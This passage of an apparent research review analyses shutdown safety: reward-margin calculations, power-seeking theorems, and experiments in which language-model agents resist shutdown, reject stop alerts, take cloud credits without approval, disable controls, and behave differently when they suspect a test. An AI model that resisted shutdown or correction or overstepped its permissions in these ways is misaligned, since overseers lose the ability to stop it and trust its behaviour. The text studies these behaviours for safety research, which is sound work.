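Even when b is known, the guarantee depends on test inputs and real inputs having similar embeddings. Gunter and colleagues warn that this may become harder to achieve as models improve. A more capable model can better tell test inputs from real ones, so their embeddings will be further apart even if the tests and users stay the same. An assessor can at least detect this by measuring the embeddings.

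The evidence is mixed on whether larger models separate test inputs from real inputs more clearly. *Evaluation Awareness Scales Predictably in Open-Weights Large Language Models* (2025) examined 15 models with 0.27 to 70 billion parameters, using linear probes to look for a direction in the embeddings along which the two kinds of input differ. The separation increased with model size, but the analysis left out the Qwen models, which didn't follow the trend.

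*Representational Depth of Evaluation Awareness Shifts With Scale in Open-Weight Language Models* (Manek, 2026) tested six sizes of Qwen 2.5 and found no steady increase in probe scores with model size. Each score is how often the probe would rank a random pair of inputs, one of each kind, in the right order, and 0.5 is chance. The score was 0.79 for the Qwen model with 3 billion parameters, 0.69 for 7 billion and 0.73 for 32 billion. In the Gemma 2 family, it fell from 0.76 to 0.59 as the models grew.

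Size is only a rough substitute for capability, so these results don't refute the warning. The scores also measure how reliably a probe separates the inputs, whereas the theorem depends on how far apart they are. Two groups of embeddings could be easy to tell apart but very close together.

The measured separation also depends on the layer. Manek found the clearest separation near the last layer in the Qwen models with 1.5 billion and 3 billion parameters, and in the first few layers in those with 14 billion and 32 billion. An assessor who always used a middle layer might therefore underestimate the separation in both groups. A later layer may also show more movement because the network has already amplified it, in which case the remaining layers would amplify it less. The assessor therefore has to measure the movement and b at the same layer.

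*Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?* (2026) argues that such probes mainly detect the standard layout of benchmark questions, and finds that they fail on free-form prompts. This weakens the case that the models recognise tests as tests, but the theorem does not depend on why the embeddings are separated. A multiple-choice question and a casual request can have distant embeddings even if the model does not recognise that one of them is a test.

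Moving an embedding in the direction found by a probe can also change what a model writes. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reports that adding this direction to the internal state of six models made them more likely to state that someone was evaluating them. The separation was present in the base version of one model, Olmo3, before its developers trained it to follow instructions, so changing only that later training may not remove it.

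If layout explains most of the separation, testers can reduce it by writing tests in the style of real requests. Gunter and colleagues think their result may suit developers who keep tests and real requests alike so that a dangerous model can't detect when people are monitoring it.

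## When the objective changes

Gunter and colleagues' theorem for near-optimal agents covers changes in both the rewards and the environment, but it doesn't specify how large those changes can be. If only the rewards change, a short calculation gives an allowable size.

### The margin rule

Suppose no reward changes by more than δ. The value of any given policy then changes by at most

δ + γδ + γ²δ + … = δ/(1 − γ)

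Let A be a policy that is optimal for the old rewards and B one that is optimal for the new rewards. Under the new rewards, B is worth at least as much as A. Going back to the old rewards can lower B's value by δ/(1 − γ) and raise A's by the same amount, so B is then worth at most 2δ/(1 − γ) less than A. If the MDP was (N, ε)-safe under the old rewards, and if

2δ/(1 − γ) < ε

then B is one of the ε-optimal policies, all of which reach the safe set within N steps on average.

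This margin rule uses Gunter and colleagues' definition of safety but does not appear in their paper. Xu (2025) gives a closely related bound in *The Policy Cliff* and describes it as standard. Under that bound, the best value an agent can attain after taking a given action changes by at most δ/(1 − γ).

In finish-or-idle, γ is 0.9, so the rule requires 20δ to be below ε. With ε = 0.9, an agent must have a value above 0.1, which means that it finishes with a probability above 0.011 per step and takes at most 91 steps on average. The rewards can then change by anything up to 0.045. A larger ε allows larger changes but guarantees less about the time to shutdown:

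| ε | Every reward must change by less than | Average time to shutdown is at most |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.005 | 3 steps |
| 0.5 | 0.025 | 11 steps |
| 0.9 | 0.045 | 91 steps |
| 0.99 | 0.0495 | 991 steps |

The tolerance stays below 0.05, because with ε = 1 the agent may take arbitrarily long. No rule could allow a tolerance above 0.05. Suppose the agent's reward is 0.95 for finishing, 0.05 for each step it idles and −0.05 for each step it is off. Finishing and idling forever are then both worth 0.5. With any larger change of this kind, the best policy never shuts down.

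However, the guaranteed times are pessimistic. As long as every change is below 0.05, the best policy still finishes on the first step. The rule also has to allow for the worst combination of changes. If only the reward for idling changes, that reward has to exceed 0.1 before idling forever becomes the best policy.

Gunter and colleagues' theorem can't cover an idling reward above about 0.01 in this example. The margin rule allows a higher reward because it deals with a simpler case, in which no new state can appear. A near-copy of shutdown therefore can't arise, so the rule doesn't need the isolation condition.

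If an agent is only roughly optimal for its new rewards, the rewards have less room to change. An agent that loses up to η under the new rewards loses up to η + 2δ/(1 − γ) under the old ones, and this total has to stay below ε. With γ = 0.9, ε = 0.9 and η = 0.3, the rewards must change by less than 0.03.

Like the bisimulation distance, the rule counts some changes that don't affect behaviour. Before measuring δ, an assessor should therefore undo any rescaling of the rewards and subtract any constant added to all of them.

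A higher discount factor makes the tolerance smaller, since the rule limits δ to at most ε(1 − γ)/2. Raising γ from 0.9 to 0.99 in finish-or-idle cuts the limit from 0.05 to 0.005. At γ = 0.99, a reward of 0.01 per step for idling is worth as much as finishing, because the agent gives far more weight to later steps.

Changing γ can also make the agent stop shutting down, even if the rewards stay the same. Suppose idling gives a reward of 0.05 per step. With γ = 0.94, idling forever is worth 0.83, so the best policy finishes at once for a reward of 1. With γ = 0.96, idling forever is worth 1.25, so the best policy never shuts down. If the reward for idling is exactly zero, no γ below 1 has this effect.

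### Jumps at a tie

If the reward for idling is 0.0999, idling forever has a value of 0.999 and the best policy shuts down after one step. If the reward is 0.1001, idling forever has a value of 1.001 and the best policy never shuts down. The best attainable value rises only from 1 to 1.001, but the time to shutdown goes from one step to infinity. When the reward is exactly 0.1, every policy has a value of 1, so the agent has no reason to prefer one over another.

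An assessor who measured only the agent's reward would find it nearly the same on either side of the tie. Xu's paper is about this difference between values and policies. It assumes that the state and action spaces are compact (as any finite set is), that the transition probabilities and rewards are continuous, and that γ is below 1. Under these assumptions, values always change smoothly with the rewards, but the best policy may jump.

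Xu proves that the best policy changes continuously as the rewards change if every state has exactly one best action, both under the original rewards and under all sufficiently similar ones. If there are also finitely many states and actions, a small enough change in the rewards leaves the best policy the same, and the policy can change only once the rewards make two actions tie for best in some state.

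For the jump, Xu assumes that at least one state has a finite number of tied best actions, two or more, and that a fixed rule selects one of them. An arbitrarily small change in the rewards can then make the agent switch actions. To construct this change, Xu raises the value of one of the tied actions that the rule didn't select, then calculates the rewards that would produce the new values. In finish-or-idle with an idling reward of 0.1, raising the value of idling from 1 to 1.001 requires increasing the idling reward to 0.1001.

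Choosing at random among tied actions doesn't prevent the jump. If an agent chooses each of two tied actions half the time, an arbitrarily small change in the objective that favors one makes the agent always choose it, which shifts half of the probability. With ten tied actions, such a change shifts nine-tenths.

These results establish only that some small change causes a jump. When the reward for idling is 0.1, lowering it makes the agent finish at once. Many ties are also irrelevant to safety, because a tie matters here only if the tied actions differ in whether they lead to shutdown. In "off", for example, both actions leave the agent off, so they are always tied.

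Such ties may be common in practice. Suppose an agent earns a reward of 1 for submitting a report and nothing afterwards, whether it exits or keeps running. After submission, exiting and running forever are equally good, so the margin is zero. A tiny bonus for answering the next message quickly would be enough to keep the agent running.

Xu describes the same pattern in language models. If developers reward only a correct final answer, sound reasoning and an invented justification can earn the same reward, so an incidental reward may determine which one the model produces. He points out that developers can use this effect deliberately, for instance by adding a small bonus for the behaviour they want. The same approach could widen the margin for shutdown.

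The jump is sharp because the agent optimises exactly. If its probability of finishing rose smoothly with the advantage of doing so, its behaviour would change gradually around the tie. Xu proves that entropy regularisation, which rewards an agent for keeping its choices random, makes the policy change smoothly with the rewards, although the change may still be large. The regularisation also reduces performance somewhat.

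### Power as average value over many goals

The margin rule doesn't help once an objective no longer resembles the original. One can then ask how many objectives favour shutdown at all. *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith et al., 2019) answers a version of this question for optimal agents, using a formal definition of power.

They define power as the ability to achieve a range of goals. To calculate the power of a state, one draws reward functions at random from some distribution, finds the best attainable value from the state under each, and averages:

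POWER(s) = (1 − γ)/γ × average of [V∗(s) − R(s)]

The formula subtracts the reward R(s) because the agent is already in s and can't influence that reward. The factor in front turns a discounted total into a reward per step.

We can apply this to the two states of finish-or-idle, "working" and "off". Turner and colleagues' model assigns rewards to states, not actions, so suppose each state has a random reward between 0 and 1, with all values equally likely. From "off", the agent can only collect that state's reward, which averages 1/2. From "working", it can stay or leave, so it gets the higher of the two rewards, which averages 2/3. If it could settle in any of 99 states, it would get 0.99 on average.

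An action is more power-seeking than another if it leads, on average, to states with more power. Idling is therefore more power-seeking than finishing, because it keeps the agent in a state with power 2/3 instead of moving it to one with power 1/2.

The result depends on the distribution of rewards. If every reward function in the distribution rewarded only being off, "off" would have the most power. Even with an agreed distribution, the action that leads to more power may not be best for most goals. Turner and colleagues construct an environment in which one action leads to a state with a power of 3/4 and another to a state with a power of 2/3, but the second action is optimal for two-thirds of reward functions. This can happen because power is an average, so a few goals that benefit greatly from a state can raise its power even if most goals favor another state.

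### Counting the permutations of a reward function

To avoid relying on one distribution, Turner and colleagues consider every way of permuting a reward function's values among the states. They call the resulting set of reward functions its orbit.

Suppose an agent can stay in any of three rooms, move between them, or move to "off", which it can't leave. The four places have rewards of 1, 0.5, 0.3 and 0. If the agent cares only about where it ends up, it settles in the place with a reward of 1. Of the 24 ways to assign the rewards, 6 give the reward of 1 to "off" and the other 18 favour staying on. With 99 rooms and 100 different rewards, "off" gets the highest reward in only 1 assignment in 100.

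The general proof starts with any reward function for which "off" is best and swaps the rewards of "off" and a given room, which produces a reward function for which the room is best. Different starting functions produce different results, so in every orbit at least as many members favour the room as favour "off".

Turner and colleagues prove two main versions. One holds for every discount factor but requires a strict symmetry. Everything the agent could do after one action must have a counterpart among the things it could do after another, identical except for the labels of the states. If the agent also can't reach the relevant states in any other way, the action with more options is optimal for at least as many members of each orbit as the other action.

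Few realistic environments are this symmetrical. Even a corridor in front of the rooms breaks the symmetry, because an agent can settle in "off" immediately but must spend a step in the corridor before settling in a room.

The other version applies to many more environments, but only to agents that maximise their average reward per step over an unlimited future. A single step has no effect on that average, so such an agent ignores the corridor, and all that matters is where it can settle. If it can settle in at least one place besides "off", then in every orbit at least as many reward functions favour avoiding "off" as favour going there. If there are two or more other places, then in at least one orbit strictly more reward functions favour avoiding "off".

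For example, when a ghost is about to catch Pac-Man, one move leads to a single "game over" state, while the others lead to thousands of places or cycles of places where he could spend the rest of the game. Staying alive is therefore best under most reward functions, even though most of them are very different from the game's actual score.

Turner and colleagues conclude that agents maximising average reward "would generally stop us from deactivating them, if physically possible". They caution that their theorems cover optimal policies in finite environments that the agent can observe in full, while trained agents are rarely optimal. They also note that counting permutations treats every member of an orbit as equally important, but developers don't choose reward functions at random and usually try to choose good ones. The theorems concern shutdown and keeping options open. Turner and colleagues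 conjecture that such agents would also take resources from others, but Thorstad notes that they offer no extended argument for this.

### How the discount factor affects the count

An agent that maximizes only its next reward has much less reason to keep its options open. Suppose it can enter "off" immediately or enter a corridor that leads to 99 rooms, and it must stay in whichever room it picks. All the rewards are random numbers between 0 and 1. If γ is zero, the agent compares only the rewards for "off" and the corridor, so each is the better choice half the time, no matter how many rooms the corridor leads to.

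For larger γ, entering the corridor is worth (1 − γ) times the corridor's reward plus γ times the reward of the best room, measured per step. The corridor's reward averages 0.5 and the best room's averages 0.99. The probability that "off" pays more is therefore

1 − 0.5(1 − γ) − 0.99γ = 0.5 − 0.49γ

This is about 26% for γ = 0.5, 6% for γ = 0.9 and 1.5% for γ = 0.99. It approaches 1%, the figure for an agent that cares only about where it ends up. (This calculation is not from Turner and colleagues, who leave the link between average reward and discount factors close to 1 for future work.)

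Making an agent more far-sighted therefore makes it less safe in two ways. A smaller change in its rewards can be enough to stop it from choosing shutdown, and fewer of the other objectives it might have would lead it to choose shutdown.

### Agents that are not optimal

*Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022) shows that the counting argument doesn't need an optimal agent. Turner and Tadepalli consider any decision rule that takes an input, such as a reward function, and returns the probability of each outcome. A rule is retargetable from one set of outcomes to another if permuting its input can switch its choice from the first set to the second.

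In their example, Pac-Man has three possible outcomes: a ghost kills him, he eats a cherry, or he eats an apple. The utilities 10, 5 and 0 can be assigned to these outcomes in six ways. The table shows, for each rule, how many of the six make it more likely to choose survival, more likely to choose death, or equally likely to choose either.

| Decision rule | Survival | Death | Equal |
|---|---|---|---|
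| Choose the highest utility | 4 | 2 | 0 |
| Choose the lowest utility | 4 | 2 | 0 |
| Choose at random, strongly favouring higher utilities | 4 | 2 | 0 |
| Choose at random among outcomes worth at least 3 | 2 | 0 | 4 |
| Choose at random, ignoring utilities | 6 | 0 | 0 |
| Always choose death | 0 | 6 | 0 |

An agent that tries to do as badly as possible avoids death as often as one that tries to do as well as possible, because there are two ways to survive and one way to die. The fourth rule is satisficing, which means accepting anything good enough. It is less biased towards survival, but no permutation makes it favour death. (Turner and Tadepalli say that two-thirds of the permutations favour survival under this rule, but by their own figures it is one-third.) Only the last rule isn't retargetable away from death, because its choice doesn't depend on the utilities.

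The general theorem depends on the number of ways to retarget a rule. Suppose that for every input that leads to shutdown, n permutations of it lead to survival instead, and that the permuted inputs are all different and are all inputs the rule could receive. Then every orbit contains at least n times as many inputs that lead to survival as lead to shutdown. With three rooms and "off", n is 3, which gives the split of 18 to 6.

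A training process can also count as a decision rule, with the reward function as its input and the trained agent's behaviour as its output. Turner and Tadepalli illustrate this with Montezuma's Revenge, a video game in which the player explores a temple. DQN, an older learning algorithm, isn't good enough to get out of the first room, so it stays there whatever rewards are given for collecting items. Go-Explore explores far more effectively and can probably learn to reach whichever items give the most reward, and most items are in other rooms.

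Turner and Tadepalli suspect that better training algorithms will generally be more retargetable, since developers want algorithms that can teach an agent many different tasks. On this view, today's agents may accept shutdown partly because they can't learn the long sequences of actions needed to prevent it. However, the argument about Go-Explore is semi-formal, and Turner and Tadepalli call its extension to real-world agents speculation.

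The count also depends on whether the agent's goals concern its actions or their outcomes. At the start of Montezuma's Revenge, the player has five actions. Suppose climbing down the ladder is the only one that doesn't lead to death. If rewards attach to the actions themselves, four-fifths of the permutations favour one of the other four, and the agent dies, whereas most permutations favour climbing down if rewards attach to where the agent ends up. An agent whose goal was to carry out the action "stop when asked" would therefore need a separate count from one whose goal was to bring about some later state of the world.

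In his doctoral dissertation, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence*, Turner (2022) summarises the theorem as showing that a larger share of inputs lead to power-seeking when more power is at stake. He also predicts that most possible objectives would give a highly intelligent AI an incentive to take over the world. This prediction goes well beyond the theorems, which don't establish that an agent in the real world would have options for taking over or be able to use them.

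### Goals that fit the training

Training favours goals that lead to the behaviour developers reward, rather than picking at random from all possible goals, and the favoured goals may be unusually safe. Krakovna and Kramar (2023), in *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents*, ask whether the counting argument still works after training has ruled out goals that don't lead to the rewarded behaviour.

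The training-compatible goal set contains all the reward functions for which the agent's behaviour during training is optimal. In the video game CoinRun, for example, developers reward an agent for reaching a coin that is always at the end of the level. The agent may have learned to value the coin or the end of the level, because both goals lead to the same behaviour unless someone moves the coin.

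Training only weakly constrains the rewards such a goal assigns to states the agent has never visited. Krakovna and Kramar therefore keep the rewards of visited states fixed and permute only those of unvisited states. They then place the agent in a new state where one action will certainly shut it down and every other action will keep it running.

In the model, the agent receives the reward for shutdown only once, but it can collect another state's reward each time it returns there. Suppose shutdown is the best choice under some compatible goal. If we swap the reward for shutdown with that of a state the agent can revisit, shutdown is no longer the best choice, provided that the discounted number of visits to that state is more than 1. If there are n such states, avoiding shutdown is better under at least n/(n + 1) of the goals in each orbit.

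For example, suppose an agent with γ = 0.9 can choose between shutdown and three rooms, each one step away. Staying in a room forever is worth 10 times the room's reward, while the shutdown reward counts once. If the four rewards are 100, 3, 2 and 1, shutdown is best in the 6 permutations where its reward is 100, since the best room is then worth only 30. A room is best in the other 18, which is exactly the share that the theorem guarantees. If the rewards are 4, 3, 2 and 1 instead, a room is best in all 24 permutations, because even when shutdown has the reward of 4, the best room is worth 30.

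The number of states that qualify grows with the discount factor. Among states the agent can stay in, only those one step away qualify when γ = 0.5, compared with those up to 22 steps away when γ = 0.9 and up to 459 steps away when γ = 0.99. This result depends on the agent being rewarded for shutdown only once. If it were rewarded on every step it was off, as in Turner and colleagues' model, a state 22 steps away would need a reward about nine times as large to match shutdown when γ = 0.9, ignoring any reward the agent received on the way.

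Krakovna and Kramar also assume that the agent learns a goal, which training selects at random from the compatible set. They assume that there are finitely many states and actions, that no reward is negative, and that the agent cannot get from the new state to any state from training.

If running could have a negative reward, as in the design by Martin, Everitt and Hutter, the count might be very different. The assumption that the choice is random is also doubtful, because Brown and Young could predict their maze agents' preferences fairly well from the agents' training history.

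The argument also appears to need an unlisted assumption, that the unvisited states are out of reach during training. Without it, the permutations are not certain to remain compatible. Suppose the agent could have taken an action during training that led to an unvisited state, but never did. If a permutation gives that state a very high reward, the untried action becomes the best one, and the goal no longer fits the agent's behaviour. The assumption is plausible when the new state belongs to a separate level of a game, but less so when an agent has the same tools in testing and in use.

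*The Veto Variable* (2026) calls the result "analytic, not experimental" and says that it replaces the assumption of optimality with one about training compatibility. Turner and Tadepalli raise a related doubt about the whole approach. Rewards change a network during training, but the network may not pursue reward, or any goal that a reward function describes well, in new situations.

### A safe objective surrounded by few others

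The margin rule and the counting theorems can both hold for the same agent. In the earlier example, an agent can move between three rooms and "off". If "off" has the reward of 1 and γ = 0.9, an agent that stays forever in the room with a reward of 0.5 loses 4.5 compared with one that shuts down at once. Any agent that loses less than 4 shuts down within 81 steps on average, so the MDP is (81, 4)-safe. By the margin rule, the agent still shuts down if the rewards change by less than 0.2, although 18 of the 24 permutations favour a room.

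Those 18 permutations don't contradict this, because each lowers the reward of "off" from 1 to 0.5 or less, which is not a small change. With 99 rooms, each with a reward of at most 0.5, the agent still tolerates any change of less than 0.2, even though "off" is the best choice under only about 1 permutation in 100.

If the best room paid 0.999 instead of 0.5, swapping its reward with that of "off" would change each by only 0.001. The safe objective would then be very close to an unsafe one, and the margin rule would allow almost no change.

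More rooms make it harder to establish that every change is small. Suppose that each room independently has a 1% chance of getting a reward from training that differs from the intended one by more than the tolerance. The chance that this happens in at least one room is about 3% with three rooms and 63% with 99.

Krakovna and Kramar's argument matters most for places the agent never visited in training, because training never tested the rewards it learned for them. If the agent values one unvisited room at 1.3, it will go there and stay, even if it values "off" and the other 98 rooms exactly as its developers intended.

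## Measuring stability in current language models

The margin rule requires a reward function, and the language-model theorem requires a sum over every state. Nobody has either for a large language model, but testers can still measure stability by experiment. They change one feature of the agent's environment, keep the rest fixed, and compare how often the agent misbehaves.

### Shutdown tests and ambiguous instructions

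In 2025 Palisade Research, an organisation that studies dangerous AI behaviour, reported that some language models sabotaged a shutdown mechanism to finish a set of maths problems. Google DeepMind's *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity*, from the same year, investigates why. The agent runs a command to fetch each problem and must submit all its answers at the end. On its third request it learns that the next request will shut the machine down, so if it obeys, it fails the task.

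Google DeepMind counted a run as compliant only if the agent ran the command again straight away. Saving its results first, or looking at the files, counted as non-compliance. The researchers then changed the instructions and the circumstances, with 1,000 runs of Gemini 2.5 Pro for each version:

| What the agent was told | Compliance |
|---|---|
| Nothing about shutdown in advance | 7% |
| A shutdown message may come, and it must comply | 84% |
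| Shutdown takes precedence over all other instructions | 100% |
| The same, and a newer model will replace it after the shutdown | 100% |
| Nothing in advance, and the shutdown comes after the task is finished | 100% |

OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini also complied in all 500 runs with the clearer instructions. Google DeepMind concluded that the earlier resistance came mostly from ambiguity, since the agent had two conflicting orders and no rule for choosing between them. However, the third version also made a second change. It told the agent to keep running the command, because in some earlier runs the agent had tried to accept shutdown by doing nothing, which looked like resistance.

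A commenter on the post objected that resisting shutdown to finish a task is what the instrumental convergence argument predicts. On this view, the result with clearer instructions shows only that the model currently gives more weight to instructions than to instrumental reasoning. One reply distinguished instrumental reasoning about one assigned task from a general tendency to survive, and argued that the experiment is evidence only for the first.

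The dispute matters less for stability than for motive, because a few sentences of instruction moved compliance from 7% to 100% whatever the cause. Palisade's clarified instructions raised compliance by less when Google DeepMind tried them in its environment, so two sincere attempts to say the same thing had different effects. A result for one wording is therefore weak evidence of how a model will behave under another.

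### Why testers compare rates

The rate of a behaviour alone rarely identifies its cause. *Propensity Inference* (Järviniemi, Makins et al., 2026), a UK AI Security Institute study, gives the example of a model that resists shutdown in a scenario designed to provoke resistance. The model may have a general tendency to preserve itself, or the testers may have found a text that could push it into almost any behaviour. Removing the threat to the model while keeping everything else the same helps to separate the two explanations. If the model interferes just as often when nothing threatens it, self-preservation is a poor explanation.

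Researchers can also test stability by swapping the agent's role. *Quantifying Self-Preservation Bias in Large Language Models* describes a 2026 benchmark in which a model recommends whether to keep an AI system or replace it. The model answers once as the current system and once as the proposed replacement, with the same performance figures both times. It is biased if it recommends keeping the current system only when it plays that role. The bias was strongest when the replacement was less than 2% better. However, the benchmark only measures recommendations, and a model that recommends keeping itself might still stop when told to.

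### Odds ratios

Järviniemi and colleagues compare rates by their odds, which are the probability that an event happens divided by the probability that it doesn't. A rise from 1% to 2% roughly doubles the odds, from 1:99 to 2:98. A rise from 33% to 50% also roughly doubles them, from about 1:2 to 1:1. Both changes therefore have an odds ratio of about 2, although the first is a rise of one percentage point and the second a rise of 17.

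The odds ratio captures large relative changes near both 0% and 100%, which differences in percentage points can hide. If a change in a model's instructions raises the share of runs in which it leaks documents from 1% to 2%, the number of leaks doubles. If the share rises from 96% to 98%, the number of runs in which the model behaves well halves. The odds ratio is about 2 in both cases, while the simple ratio of the two rates is 2 in the first case and only 1.02 in the second.

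To estimate the effects of several features at once, Järviniemi and colleagues use logistic regression:

P(unsanctioned action) = 1/(1 + exp(−b − c₁ − c₂ − … − c₁₂))

Here b sets the starting rate for a given model and environment, and each c is the effect of one feature. Adding a feature with effect c multiplies the odds by exp(c). If three features each double the odds, together they multiply the odds by eight, which raises a rate of 1% to about 7.5% and a rate of 33% to about 80%.

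This formula assumes that a feature multiplies the odds by the same amount whatever the other features are, which can be wrong. In finish-or-idle, for example, raising the discount factor can stop the agent from shutting down, but only if idling gives a positive reward. Averaging the effect over cases with and without that reward would give an estimate that is inaccurate for both.

An odds ratio also doesn't show how much harm to expect. A person deciding whether to use an agent has more reason to worry about a rise from 33% to 50%, which adds 17 bad runs per hundred, than about a rise that adds only one. The difference in percentage points is therefore the better measure of how much a change reduces safety, though the odds ratio is useful for studying what influences a model.

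### What a clean record leaves open

If an agent misbehaves with probability p in each run, the probability of seeing no misbehavior in n independent runs is (1 − p)ⁿ, which falls to 5% when p is about 3/n. A tester who sees none in n runs can therefore rule out, with 95% confidence, only rates above about 3/n. After 168 clean runs, the true rate could still be about 1.8%, and a company that ran such an agent 10,000 times a day might see 180 cases a day. After Google DeepMind's 1,000 compliant runs, the rate could still be about 0.3%.

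Measuring a change takes more runs than measuring a rate. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 1% to 2% at the usual 5% significance level, a tester needs about 2,300 runs in each condition. For a rise from 33% to 50%, which has the same odds ratio, about 140 are enough. Testers therefore have a strong incentive to use scenarios in which misbehaviour is common, which creates a problem discussed below.

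### Which features change behaviour

Järviniemi and colleagues built 11 environments in which a model could do something its users wouldn't want. In one, an assistant that sorts messages for a chief executive could suppress a message recommending that the company discontinue the assistant. In another, a model reviewing the work of copies of itself could recommend the copies for use even though they had cheated. The researchers independently varied 12 features and collected 628,653 samples from 23 models.

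They called six of the features strategic because these affect whether the unsanctioned action would serve the model's goals:

- whether the model has a stated goal
- whether that goal conflicts with what people want
- whether it faces a threat such as replacement
- whether anyone will review its actions
- whether the action would work
- whether its reasoning is private

The other six included instructions to avoid misaligned behaviour, instructions to act independently, the amount of irrelevant material and the date.

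The researchers compared the two groups by how much each improved the regression's predictions. Each group accounted for about half of the improvement, and for most models the strategic share was between 30% and 70%. This is a share of what the 12 features explain together, so it doesn't measure how much of a model's behaviour they explain. The strategic share showed no trend with capability, although more capable models tended to respond more strongly to a goal conflict, with large differences between models.

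Much of that trend came from the newest Claude models in the study, especially in one environment. In it, the user asks the assistant to send an email opposing an urgent purchase of computer chips, and not sending it counts as the unsanctioned action. These models almost always sent the email when there was no goal conflict, but when there was one, they often asked the user for clarification first. Järviniemi and colleagues point out that this might be a reasonable response to a tense situation, so the trend could reflect caution as much as misalignment.

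Whether the unsanctioned action would work had little effect on the models' choices. A near-optimal agent of the kind in Gunter and colleagues' first theorem wouldn't take a risk with nothing to gain, so this is some evidence that the models were not choosing mainly by consequences. The evidence is limited because clues about whether an action would work were often subtle, while threats and conflicts filled several paragraphs.

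Results varied widely between environments. Claude Haiku 4.5 took the unsanctioned action in 89% of its runs in one corporate email environment and in none of its 1,448 runs in another. An average over such environments therefore depends mostly on which ones the testers built.

In *Instrumental Choices*, Wiedermann-Möller, Dung and Andriushchenko (2026) tried to make the situations more ordinary. They gave ten models seven tasks in a computer terminal. Each task had an official route and a shortcut, such as taking cloud credits from another team without approval or disabling the control that would shut down a training run. Each task had eight variants, and each model did every variant three times, for 1,680 runs in all. Programs checked the final state of the computer to see whether the model had used the shortcut.

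The agents used it in 86 runs, or 5.1%. Two Gemini models accounted for 57 of these runs, and three tasks accounted for 73. Use also differed widely between variants. The counts below are calculated from the total and the differences that Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues report, and the odds ratios compare each variant with the first.

| Variant | Shortcuts in 210 runs | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|
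| Baseline: shortcut forbidden, official route open | 4 | 1 |
| Someone is watching | 6 | 1.5 |
| Vague policy on the shortcut | 14 | 3.7 |
| Critical stakes | 4 | 1 |
| Critical stakes with existential framing | 3 | 0.7 |
| Shortcut permitted and useful | 17 | 4.5 |
| Shortcut permitted but useless | 1 | 0.2 |
| Shortcut forbidden, official route blocked | 37 | 11 |

Blocking the official route raised the rate from 1.9% to 17.6%. Telling the agents that the task was critical made no difference. The ratios are rough because the baseline had only four cases. With two fewer, the last ratio would have doubled to 22.

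The policy allowed the shortcut in 18 of the 86 runs, so the overall rate doesn't measure only rule-breaking. In those 18 runs, agents used the shortcut 17 times when it helped with the task and once when it didn't. Usefulness clearly mattered here, unlike in the UK study, perhaps because the agents could see for themselves whether the shortcut would help.

In the blocked variant, an agent must either break the rule or leave the task unfinished. GPT-5.5, for example, reported that it was still 500 credits short and stopped. GLM-5.1 took the credits from another team and wrote that the finance department would reconcile the transfer later. Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues repeated the blocked variant with the two Gemini models on the three tasks where shortcuts were most common. The models used the shortcut in 13 of 18 runs. A reminder to report obstacles instead of breaking policy reduced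 this to 4 of 18, as did an approved way of recording that the task was blocked.

Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.5 never used a shortcut in 168 runs each. But only 21 of each model's runs had a blocked route, where shortcuts were most common, and 21 runs without a shortcut can't rule out a rate of 13%. The three repetitions of each variant are also nearly the same test, so they provide less information than independent runs would.

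### Mistakes in judging what an agent did

An experiment can also misclassify behaviour. *SysAdmin* (Azarm, Wei and Nambiar, 2026) tested seven models as system administrators on a Linux machine. Each model did ten runs of ten tasks under each of four conditions, for 2,800 tasks in all. A language model acting as judge flagged 51 tasks (1.82%) as power-seeking. Human reviewers checked the flagged tasks and overturned 11 of the judgments, leaving 40 (1.4%).

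They also ran a positive control, a test on a case where the right answer is known. They explicitly told Gemini 2.5 Pro to acquire privileges and to persist despite termination signals, and the judge flagged all 40 runs. The judge can therefore recognise blatant power-seeking, but this is little evidence that it would catch an agent that quietly keeps an extra permission.

Azarm and colleagues reviewed only a sample of the 2,749 tasks that the judge passed. They agreed with the judge on every task in the sample and assumed it was right about the rest. If it was wrong about 1% of them, it missed another 27 cases, and the true total is two-thirds higher than the corrected one.

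Some of the confirmed cases may not be power-seeking in any interesting sense. Gemini 2.5 Pro had the highest corrected rate, at 5.6%. It could see the names of upcoming tasks and often started the next one without being asked, inventing the requirements. Azarm and colleagues attribute much of this to hallucination, but their method didn't distinguish hallucination from deliberate expansion of the agent's role.

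In the study, threatening agents with termination if they passed fewer than 70% of their tests had no consistent effect. The threat alone was associated with a drop in the raw rate from 2% to 1%, but with 700 tasks in each condition, that is a difference of seven cases and could easily be chance. When the agents knew that someone would look for cheating, the rate was 2.14% with or without the threat.

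Task length had a clearer effect. Agents sought power in 8.7% of tasks that took 16 to 20 turns, compared with 1.0% of those that took five or fewer. Longer tasks give agents more opportunities to seek power, as with the slow agent in the earlier example, but if each turn carried the same risk, the rate would be about five times as high, not nine. Difficulty probably plays a part, and so does hallucination in Gemini's case.

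The 1.82% excludes the result closest to a shutdown test, which Azarm and colleagues recorded separately as resistance to goal modification. Mid-task, the agents received a security alert ordering them to abandon the task, with a code from their original instructions. Claude Opus 4.6 rejected 60% to 70% of these alerts, and GPT-5.2 refused in about 40% of runs. Each refusal left the operator with an agent that didn't stop, whatever its reason. The alerts arrived as ordinary user messages, and Claude reasoned that an attacker had stolen the code, while GPT-5.2 asked for a signed message. Biyani and colleagues' experiments with digital signatures ran into the same problem.

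### Awareness of being tested

An agent that recognises a test may behave better than usual because it expects to be watched, but it may also behave worse. In 33% of the runs where Gemini 2.5 Pro failed to comply with Google DeepMind's original shutdown message, it considered whether the message was part of the real puzzle. Among failures after an advance warning, the figure was 89%. Some apparent resistance may therefore be an attempt to solve the puzzle.

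Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues searched their transcripts for such remarks and confirmed 11 clear cases in 1,680 runs. The agent didn't use the shortcut in ten of them. Such a search finds only what an agent writes down, and some providers encrypt or summarise a model's reasoning, so nobody knows how many cases it missed.

Awareness of being tested is a particular problem for experiments that vary one feature, because the feature may change both the awareness and the behaviour. Järviniemi and colleagues found that introducing a goal conflict made the Claude 4.5 models more likely to say that they were in a test. The effect was modest, with an odds ratio of 2 or less, but greater awareness could have caused part of any change in behaviour. The most capable models also behaved slightly differently when their instructions used a label for private reasoning that is common in published safety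 tests. The label should have made no difference, which suggests that models can pick up such cues in training.

In 2026, agents being tested with live internet access took unauthorised actions that affected real computer systems outside the tests. These incidents prove that such behaviour isn't confined to simulations, but calculating how often it occurs also requires a count of comparable runs without incidents.

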